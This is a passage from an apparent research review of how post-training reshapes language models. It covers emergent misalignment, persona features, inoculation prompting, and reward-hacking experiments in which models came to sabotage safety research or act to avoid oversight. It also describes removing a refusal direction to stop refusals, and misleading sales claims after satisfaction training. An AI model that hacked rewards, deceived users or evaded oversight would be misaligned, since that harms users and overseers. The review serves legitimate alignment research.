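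But the difference between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" reached 0.89 without any probe. The output retained nearly all the information, and the model's threshold was in the wrong place. Moving the threshold by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

The possibility of a shifted threshold is a good reason to check a model's output scores before concluding that it conceals what it represents. A shifted threshold cannot explain a negative d′, because moving the threshold does not reorder the scores. A model can have both problems, as the Apertus base model did. It answered "False" to nearly every negated statement, and its scores favored "True" more for the false ones than for the true ones.

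### Locating the change

An assistant has the same architecture as its base model and is trained starting from that model's weights, so their layers are similar enough to swap. In model stitching, a researcher feeds the activations from the lower layers of one version into the upper layers of the other. If the hybrid answers like the assistant, the layers taken from the assistant are enough to produce that behaviour.

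Laubrock did this with the base version of Apertus and the version released after supervised fine-tuning. These are the results for 300 pairs of negated statements, where the maximum d′ is 4.15:

| Lower layers | Upper layers | d′ of answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 from the base model | – | −0.87 |
| 8 base | 24 fine-tuned | 4.15 |
| 12 base | 20 fine-tuned | 1.33 |
| 16 base | 16 fine-tuned | −0.94 |
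| 8 fine-tuned | 24 base | 1.21 |
| 12 fine-tuned | 20 base | 4.15 |
| All 32 from the fine-tuned model | – | 4.15 |

The repair depends mainly on layers 9 to 16, with some help from the layers below. For authorship, the important weights were in even lower layers. On the textbook summaries, putting eight fine-tuned layers under 24 base layers reduced d′ from 0.43 to −0.50. The fine-tuned model scored −0.04, so the hybrid did worse than both of its source models. Stitching can evidently create effects of its own, at least for a judgement so close to chance.

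Activation patching shows which part of the prompt matters. Marks and Tegmark copied activations between two prompts in one model, whereas Laubrock copied them between two models reading the same prompt. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the donor model on the prompt and save its activations after a chosen layer.
2. Run the other model on the same prompt, replacing its activations at chosen words with the saved ones.
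3. Check how far its answers move towards the donor's.

Laubrock studied judgments of authorship by swapping activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus at layer 16 of 32. Swapping those for the text being judged changed almost nothing, but swapping those for the question and answer cue after it transferred essentially the whole difference between the two versions. By that layer, post-training had changed what the models took from the text when answering.

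For negated statements, the repair was again at the words after the statement from about the middle of the network onward in all four models tested. In lower layers, some of it was in the statement itself. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into an otherwise unchanged base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the repair. The same happened when the statement came before the question, so OLMo 2 had learned to represent "not" differently even before the question appeared. In the other three models, the statement's share peaked at between 19% and 45%. A change in readout therefore describes authorship in OLMo 2 well, but it accounts for only part of the change for negation.

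Patching also can't show which computation produced a difference. Information from a statement has already spread to the words after it in earlier layers, so a patch at a given layer shows only where the difference has reached by that layer.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, applied a related method to models fine-tuned for narrow tasks. As a model writes, it stores a summary of each earlier token for its attention mechanism to use. Loos and Eberle gave the base model the fine-tuned model's summaries. Habits such as replying in German transferred well, and emergent misalignment largely transferred too. After training on bad medical advice, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave none on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's summaries. Skills such as extracting records in a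 fixed format mostly did not transfer.

This supports the view that emergent misalignment brings out behaviour the base model can already produce. However, the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion weights and one gentle training recipe. The models depended less on the stored summaries when trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that follow misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. The attention components responsible already exist after pretraining, and post-training changes when and how strongly the model uses them. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) instead found the greatest effect in late layers. Across six pairs of models, the assistants settled on their next word later in the network than the base models did. But this measures the whole prediction, and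 a particular judgement may change in different layers.

### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison, covered more kinds of behaviour. It compared base models, versions with only supervised fine-tuning, and finished assistants, mainly from the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families.

To study stored knowledge, the researchers used Marks and Tegmark's patching method to map which layers and words affected a model's verdict on a statement. In the Llama family, the maps before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher, though the maps were coarse because they set every value in the lower half of the range to zero. Patching between models was more informative. The base model's activations nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the post-trained model's activations often failed in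 the base model. Post-training had kept the old representations usable while adding new ones that the base model could not use.

Post-training hardly changed truth directions. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on the Llama base model classified the assistant's activations with an accuracy within four percentage points of that of a probe trained on the assistant itself. The base model's direction also steered the assistant's answers about as well as the assistant's own direction did.

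Laubrock found worse transfer at the final word of the prompt, particularly in the upper third of the network. The two results are compatible, because Du and colleagues read the layer where truth was most strongly encoded, and their six sets did not include the negated statements. Ying and colleagues found that detection of deference to users was weaker after post-training, so a stable direction for simple facts does not mean that every kind of truthfulness is stable.

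Post-training changed refusal much more. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. They then added this direction to make a model refuse harmless requests, or removed it to stop the model refusing harmful ones.

| Llama 3.1 8B assistant | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
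| No intervention | 0% | 98% |
| Its own refusal direction | 100% | 1% |
| The base model's direction | 8% | 95% |

The assistant's refusals evidently rely on something that its base model's direction doesn't capture. This may be partly because the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, which left less refusal behaviour for the method to find. Still, adding the base direction made the version with supervised fine-tuning alone refuse 85% of harmless requests.

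Assistants also tend to be more confident than base models. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in entropy neurons, which make a prediction more or less certain without changing which word is most likely. The entropy neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so they do not explain the difference.

### Finding the cause

Developers change many things at once when they turn a base model into an assistant. They train it on example dialogues and preference data, sometimes add answers from a larger model, and use a different prompt format. Comparing the two models can establish that something changed and help locate the change in the network, but it can't identify which part of the training was responsible. Differences between model families may also come from their developers' training methods.

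In OLMo 2 and Apertus, which have checkpoints released between training stages, most of the changes Laubrock measured appeared during supervised fine-tuning. Of the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, 2,685 asked for a statement to be judged true or false. A search found none that asked whether an AI had written a text. This fits the finding that post-training repaired judgements of truth and impaired judgements of AI authorship, but many other parts of the data could also have caused these changes.

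Laubrock therefore ran a controlled experiment, training every version of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some versions also trained on 1,994 judgements about whether a person or an AI had written a German news text, with either correct or random labels.

| Texts judged (d′ of answers) | No added judgements | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
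| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on about 2,000 correct examples turned useless answers into good ones on three kinds of text, but made answers worse than chance on the fourth. The probes' results barely changed on the chats, where they scored 1.42 before training and between 1.32 and 1.45 after. Probes for the text itself also transferred between the original and trained models with almost no loss.

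Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the original base model, then applied it to the chats, where it ranked human and AI messages in the wrong order. The answers of the models trained on correct labels had a correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores, compared with 0.04 for models trained on random labels. Training had taught the model to use a signal it already represented, and the model kept using that signal on the chats, where it was misleading. If the model had been tested only on news texts, training would have seemed to give it knowledge it already had.

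The experiment shows that a small amount of data can set the direction of a readout. It does not explain why the released OLMo 2 assistant got worse at judging newspaper segments and textbook summaries, because the 20,000 ordinary conversations did not reproduce that decline.

### Training on user satisfaction

Post-training can also weaken the link between a model's evidence and its claims. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. The paper studies Llama models trained with human feedback to maximise users' immediate satisfaction in a simulated online shop.

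In each scenario, a customer wants a product with some feature, and the assistant has private information about the cheapest option. According to that information, the feature is present, absent or unspecified. In one example, a customer asks which of three televisions has an OLED screen, but the panel type is unspecified for two of them. Before the training, the model reported that it had no information about those two. Afterwards, it suggested that they could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

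| Llama 3 8B: the assistant's information | Claimed the feature was present, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues measured the association between information and claim with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. The association fell from 0.575 to 0.269. To see whether the model had become confused, they also asked the question in multiple-choice form and treated the probability of the answer as the model's belief. They conclude that the model could still tell what was true but had become less committed to reporting it.

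For a direct measure of this, they defined a Bullshit Index,

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

where *p* is the probability from the multiple-choice question, *y* is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it does not, and *r* is the correlation between them. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its measured beliefs. A consistent liar would score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs, only in reverse. The index rose by about 0.29 after the training.

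Indifference to truth may be too strong a description, however. A model that became more likely to say yes would also show a weaker association, because nearly all its claims would be positive whatever information it had. For yes-or-no claims, sensitivity (d′) is *z* of the positive rate when the feature is present minus *z* of the positive rate when it is absent. The percentages in the table give a d′ of about 2.3 before training and 1.5 after. Sensitivity fell by about a third while Cramér's V fell by more than half, so a large part of the change looks like a lower threshold for saying yes.

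The evidence about belief is also limited because the relevant facts were in the prompt. The experiment therefore tested whether the model reported what it had just read, not whether training had altered knowledge from pretraining. Multiple-choice answers are also behaviour, and as in *Knowingly Wrong*, training may not have affected them simply because it never used that format. Liang and colleagues did not use truth probes, which could have tested whether the model still represented the missing feature as missing while recommending the product.

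## What changes inside the network

Training can change a model's activations a great deal without changing which statements it represents as true. A truth probe measures only one of the thousands of directions in those activations, so it can miss changes along the others. Researchers have also compared fine-tuned models with their originals more directly. Some of the differences they found mostly reflect the topic of the training text. Others seem to reflect the kind of character the model plays, which may explain why training on a narrow subject sometimes affects a model's behaviour on unrelated ones.

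### Traces of the training topic

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models on text that had nothing to do with their training. They ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. If *h*<sub>*j*</sub> is the activation at position *j*, the average difference is

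*δ*<sub>*j*</sub> = mean over all texts of [*h*<sub>*j*</sub>(fine-tuned) − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>(original)]

Averaging over so many texts cancels out most of what is specific to each one and leaves a shift that occurs in the fine-tuned model whatever text it processes.

The researchers decoded this shift using a prompt containing several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, a pattern that leads the model to copy. They replaced the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of *δ* and recorded which words the model was then most likely to produce. These included "Culinary" and "masterful" for a model trained on false documents about baking. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding *δ* at every token as it wrote, at the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the baking model wrote about the science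 of cakes instead. A model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including 20 with implanted false facts and six with emergent misalignment. To measure how much the differences reveal, they had GPT-5 investigate each model without telling it what the model had learned. A second model graded GPT-5's conclusions from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant finding the broad topic and higher grades required specific details.

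| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The differences revealed the topic of a model's training much more reliably than the specific claims in it. Someone could know that a model had read about baking without knowing that it accepts 450°F as the right temperature.

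Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them all slightly better by always giving baking-related words a higher probability. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along *δ* with the same part of the original model's. Removing the trace in this way made all three models tested worse at predicting the training documents and made two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

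If that explanation is right, less uniform training data should leave a weaker trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and mixed in as many as 80,000 ordinary texts. Even 4,000 ordinary texts reduced the trace considerably, and when there were equal numbers of each, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. The implanted fact also became weaker in Llama 3.2 1B, but much less so in the other two models.

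A model can therefore carry a large internal trace without having changed its belief, and it can keep a belief after most of the trace has gone. Slocum and colleagues used the same equal mixture in their main experiments, so the models they trained probably carried little of this trace, though those models defended many of their claims. Probe lift also largely cancels out a shift of this kind.

The trace is a more serious problem for research that uses narrowly trained models to stand in for ordinary ones. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training. They also compared a narrowly trained assistant with its pretrained base model, so that the difference also included all of its post-training. The investigator still identified the narrow topic about as well as before. A method for finding hidden changes might therefore work well on research models, because their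 training topic is so prominent, but fail on a released assistant.

### A shared direction for different harms

Models trained on different harmful subjects can also change in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. The directions they got were nearly the same. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the cosines between them were mostly above 0.8. A direction taken from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

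Some of the same components also contribute to the behaviour. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on each of the three subjects. They then looked for the attention heads (the separate units of the attention mechanism) that pushed activations most strongly towards misalignment. The same three heads were among the top five in every model. Replacing the output of a model's top five heads with that of the original cut misaligned answers from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports, but only from 39% to 23% for medicine. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, and the remaining misalignment shows that other components also contribute.

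Li and colleagues found that the convergence depends heavily on the form of the training data. They compared directions from 32-billion-parameter models trained on more varied datasets, including one in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical advice and the unpopular tastes as computer code.

| Datasets compared | Average cosine |
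|---|---|
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes, both as conversation | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Medical advice as conversation and as code | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Medical advice as conversation, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Training on bad medical advice changed the network in a way that had more in common with training on a fondness for ugly music than with training on the same medical content written as code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. So models trained on conversational advice do share a direction, but it isn't a universal direction for misalignment.

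The form of the data also affects how far misalignment spreads. On average, datasets written as code produced about half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that misalignment spread easily to new subjects if the task stayed the same, but much less to new tasks.

Li and colleagues could partly predict the spread of misalignment before fine-tuning. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the centre of the training prompts in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. This figure is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer predicted best, so a prediction for a single prompt would be less accurate. Still, it shows that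 emergent misalignment, though broad, varies systematically in strength across prompts.

### Why the broad solution is easier

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training data by giving bad advice only about medicine. A later paper by Soligo and colleagues, as summarised in *Knowingly Wrong*, argues that models instead learn to give bad advice more broadly because that solution is easier for the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

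The claim rests on two properties, efficiency and stability. One solution is more efficient than another if it reaches a lower training loss with a weight change of the same size. It is more stable if small changes to its weights raise that loss less. On efficiency, the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports the group's finding that the generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow data. Turner and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with a tiny weight change, a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix.

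In an independent study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also failed to find the narrow solution. They tried 29 schedules for varying the learning rate during training, but none steered the optimizer towards a solution that fitted the data equally well with less broad misalignment. However, they used only one model and one subject, and changing the learning rate may be a poor way to reach such a solution even where one exists.

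Stability is harder to judge from related work. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured how sharply loss rises when the weights of Qwen 2.5 14B move along directions linked to misalignment. The total curvature was about seven times that of comparable random directions, so the model can't drift along them with almost no increase in loss. Flatness therefore doesn't explain the spread or why the broad solution is easy. The measurement covers only the loss around the starting point, so it doesn't settle how stable the solution is once the model has reached it.

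The training method also affects which solution the model learns. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that training Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code with a low-rank adapter produced broad misalignment, but training all the weights on the same data did not. Activations moved towards a misaligned persona in the first case and away from it in the second. The broad solution may therefore be easier to learn mainly when an adapter restricts how the weights can change. Many experiments on emergent misalignment use such adapters, and all three bad-advice models that Nadaf studied were trained with them.

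### Persona vectors

Neither efficiency nor stability explains what the broad solution consists of. One proposal is that harmful training makes the model play a different character. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors to measure and control traits such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one:

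1. Write prompts that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, and have the model answer questions under both.
2. Have another model judge the answers, and keep the coherent ones that match their prompt.
3. Average the activations over the words of each answer, then subtract the average for the suppressed trait from the average for the expressed one.

The result is the vector *v*. To steer a model, the researchers add a scaled copy to its activations *h* at a chosen layer:

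*h* ← *h* + *c* · *μ* · *v* / |*v*|

Here *μ* is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so *c* = 0.1 means a push one tenth of that length. In one example, a user asks about a neighbour's lost wallet, and the evil persona advises keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty.

Chen and colleagues found that the more fine-tuning shifted activations along a persona vector, the more the model tended to show the corresponding trait. They proposed checking before training whether the data would cause this shift. In *Knowingly Wrong*, persona vectors flagged the false-fact datasets but did not predict which framing would cause more misalignment.

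Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced these vectors through the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. They could extract usable vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced them. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. A direction can evidently rotate a long way during training and keep much of its effect, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting the rotation of truth directions in misaligned models.

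### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for the relevant directions without choosing a trait first. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using prompts likely to elicit misaligned answers. They used steering to test the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and found ten with a strong effect on misalignment.

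The strongest feature was the "toxic persona." In pretraining text, it responds most to speech by morally questionable characters, and in chat data it responds to prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training by giving the model a role. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

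The toxic persona feature also worked as a warning sign. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned behaviour first appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The change in this feature perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in the study, but this is less surprising because the researchers had selected features that rose in nine of those models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned training strengthened similar features for deception, sarcasm and role-based attacks in four open models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned.

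However, no single feature reproduces emergent misalignment. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire reduced its accuracy. Each set of training data produced a different mixture of misaligned behaviours, and no mixture matched the effects of any one feature. A model can therefore become more malicious without making more factual errors, and some factual errors may come from a sarcastic manner rather than changed knowledge.

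### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) combine such findings into a general account of AI assistants. To predict text by many kinds of people, a model has to learn during pretraining how different characters think and talk. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the model behaves in conversation.

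In a strict version of this account, training works like updating on evidence about who is speaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious. A well-meaning assistant would slip a security hole into someone's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each example of such code then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so they are about 1 to 2 after one example and about 25 to 1 after two. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it equally often and the odds would not change. This would explain why Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment when users requested the insecure code, and why inoculation prompting works.

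Documents may also shape a model's behaviour without containing any examples of it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although its training contained no demonstrations of this.

Nadaf's main experiment is a strong test of whether the relevant structure exists before harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen 2.5 14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the speaker. Nadaf found similar sets of directions across four subjects, including code and medicine. Removing the shared directions from the activations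 throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

So the directions exist before the harmful training and can cause misalignment. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not separate the broader misalignment from the narrow behaviour. And because Nadaf started from a model already trained as an assistant, it's unclear whether the directions came from pretraining or post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' work makes pretraining a more plausible source, at least for similar traits.

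Other results limit how much the account can explain. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that some features appear only after post-training, though one study put them at under 1%. Weckauff and colleagues note that the account doesn't predict how coherent a selected character will be, and their misaligned models often described themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct, which the selection of a character would not explain.

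Li and colleagues object that a model prompted to be evil is about equally evil across questions, whereas fine-tuned models behave worse on questions close to their training data. This rules out a complete switch to an evil character. It is weaker evidence against a partial switch, in which the chance of getting the evil character depends on the question. But if the character can vary with every prompt, the account needs to specify when it will change, or it will fit almost any result.

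### A new character or a new picture of the world

The main alternative is that some training changes the model's picture of the world, which every character it plays would then share. The two accounts lead to different predictions.

| | Selecting a character | Revising the picture of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Which claims change | Those the character would believe or assert, on any subject | The trained claims and those that follow from them |
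| Same content, different motive for saying it | A large difference, because the motive reveals character | Little difference, because the facts are the same |
| Asking the trained model to play someone else | Much of the change disappears | The change remains |

The first account better explains why motive affects emergent misalignment, which insecure code did not cause when users had asked for it. Vetter and colleagues found that training on certain human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers generated from the same content did. The persona account can explain this difference, because someone else's text is weak evidence about the Assistant. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that misalignment spreads most readily when the training data resembles the test questions.

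The pattern of changed claims is more ambiguous. In Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned models, truth-probe scores rose for denials of atrocities. Bad medical advice is not evidence about history, but a malicious character might well deny atrocities, so the rise could come from a change of character. Sturgeon and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the model's view of the world has changed. The probe scores alone can't show which interpretation is right, because Lampinen and colleagues saw truth scores reverse when only the model's role in a conversation changed. Neither interpretation easily explains why the insecure-code model's scores fell for statements favouring betrayal and AI dominance.

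Synthetic documents fit the second account better. The baking documents describe ovens and recipes, not an assistant, so they give the model little evidence about the assistant's character. Both accounts can be true of the same model. Explaining the Pangolin experiment requires both, because the model had to learn a fact from documents before it could use that fact to play a character.

Ordinary post-training can affect what a model predicts outside its own role as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model predicted the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time, while its pretrained version was usually close to even between the two. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over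 to other characters, or that the model may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like.

The most direct test would be to change the models' role. Researchers could prompt a misaligned model and a baking model to answer as a careful historian or an experienced baker, then repeat the truth probes and the challenges. If emergent misalignment is mainly a character that training has selected, the scores for atrocity denials should fall back towards their original level. The baking model should still give 450°F as the oven temperature.

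## Later training as a test of implanted beliefs

Most tests of belief depth examine a model after its training has ended, but researchers can also test a belief by training the model further and seeing what it learns. For example, a new employee might see a colleague break into the office safe. If she thinks he is a thief, she may conclude that the firm tolerates theft, but if she knows the firm hired him to test the safe, she learns only that the safe is weak. Similarly, a model that really believed some behaviour was harmless should be able to learn it without becoming worse in other ways.

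*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) applies this test to reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Models can learn to do this during reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models that learned to hack coding tasks also became misaligned elsewhere and, for example, sabotaged safety research. The researchers could prevent this spread by changing the training prompt, and Jose and Stastny asked whether an implanted belief could do the same.

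### Inoculation prompting

To inoculate a model against an unwanted behaviour, the trainer adds an instruction to each training example that tells the model to produce the behaviour or presents it as acceptable, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, the trained model answered later questions in English, though still often in capitals.

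The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The content of the prompt mattered, because a similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors gave no protection.

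Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the examples less surprising, so the model has less to learn from them. If a model gives the next word in an example probability *p*, a training step raises that word's raw score in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Spanish word has probability 0.02 without the prompt and 0.90 with it. The increase is then proportional to 0.98 without the prompt and 0.10 with it. Because the prompt already makes Spanish likely, training pushes the model only weakly towards speaking Spanish everywhere.

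If this is right, the prompts that best bring out a behaviour before training should also inoculate best. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found this relationship in four of the five cases they tested, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the original model hack, yet they still reduced the hacking it learned. The prompts may have made hacking more likely without making it common enough to observe, or something other than surprise may have contributed.

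An experiment by Tan and colleagues comes close to testing belief. They trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, using one of those sentences as the prompt. "You are Bob" limited the spread of Spanish about as well as a plain instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was less effective at limiting the spread of capitals. An association that a model has only just learned can therefore change what it learns from later examples, though not reliably.

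Those experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny report that inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic's researchers tried. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, failed to reproduce the benefit. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with six prompts, some permitting or requesting hacking and others forbidding it. The model learned to hack under all six. On the two tests that showed the most misalignment, models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates, the opposite of what Anthropic had found.

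This is weak evidence against the method, because Golechha and colleagues ran each prompt only once and most of their misalignment rates were low, which left little for an inoculation prompt to prevent. They also used a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, and their later runs suggested that more misalignment would appear without it. Jose and Stastny used five runs per condition on a larger model, and their inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

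### Documents with the same message

Inoculation prompting works only if the developer controls the training prompts. A belief implanted beforehand might protect a model during later training that the developer does not control. To test this, Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents, roughly 200 million tokens, in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their systems. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

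On all the behavioural tests of belief depth, including those that challenge the claim, the model showed the belief significantly more often than the original model did. Jose and Stastny added a test in which the model judged examples of reward hacking like those it would later learn from. It rated them more favourably than the original model did, whether they were presented as its own work or another model's. On average, it viewed hacking even more positively than the original model did under one of the inoculation prompts.

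The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect test cases, so that an honest solution would fail. The system prompt told the model about flaws in the scoring. They gave untreated copies of Llama the same training, some with an inoculation prompt and some without. As a control, they trained other copies on a version of the task without the flaws.

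The misalignment score is an average of ten measures. Eight come from conversations in which another AI system tries to draw out deception, harmful compliance and similar behaviour. The other two come from workplace scenarios in which the model could harm someone to avoid oversight or to gain influence.

The models trained on the documents became more misaligned than the untreated models that had learned to hack. If the documents had inoculated them, they should have learned to hack and otherwise behaved much as before. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five untreated runs between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, the actual division gives the largest difference, which has a probability of 1/126, or 0.008, of happening by chance. The models trained on documents also scored higher on each of the ten measures.

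Part of this difference existed before the reinforcement learning. In the scenario about avoiding oversight, training on the documents alone raised the misalignment rate from about zero to about 0.9, which adds 0.09 to an average of ten measures. Jose and Stastny can't fully explain the jump, and they note that critics consider this kind of scenario unrealistic. They therefore recalculated the scores without it:

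| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The rise was four times as large in the model trained on documents. When that model trained on the repaired task instead, it reached only 0.334, so most of the rise depended on learning to hack. The models trained on documents also learned to hack sooner, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. Both groups ended up hacking nearly every time, and misalignment in the models trained on documents stopped rising once they were hacking that often.

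The model's stated approval of hacking therefore did not reliably predict what it would learn from hacking, which is why Jose and Stastny call its beliefs shallow. They tested those beliefs only through the model's behaviour, so the study does not show whether a truth probe would have revealed the weakness in advance.

### Adding an association and overriding one

Jose and Stastny ran a second experiment to check whether documents can influence later reinforcement learning at all. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents in which AI systems that hack their rewards also tend to be consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions by their outcomes. Neither the documents alone nor reward hacking alone made Llama much more consequentialist. After training on the documents and then learning to hack its rewards, Llama gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to ethical questions significantly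 more often.

They conclude that documents can add an association more easily than override one. The original model had no strong link between hacking and consequentialism, so the documents could create one. It presumably had a link between hacking and bad character, learned from far more text than any set of synthetic documents contains. The second experiment used less than a third as many tokens as the first, so its success can't be due to more training text.

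However, the two experiments differ in other ways besides the novelty of the association. The successful one measured the reasons a model gives when answering ethical questions, whereas the unsuccessful one mostly measured how a model behaves under pressure or temptation. Documents may affect stated reasons more easily than behavior. The consequentialism documents also described what reward hackers are like, while the other experiment's documents argued that hacking is useful. A closer comparison would use documents in which AI systems learn to hack but otherwise remain honest and harmless.

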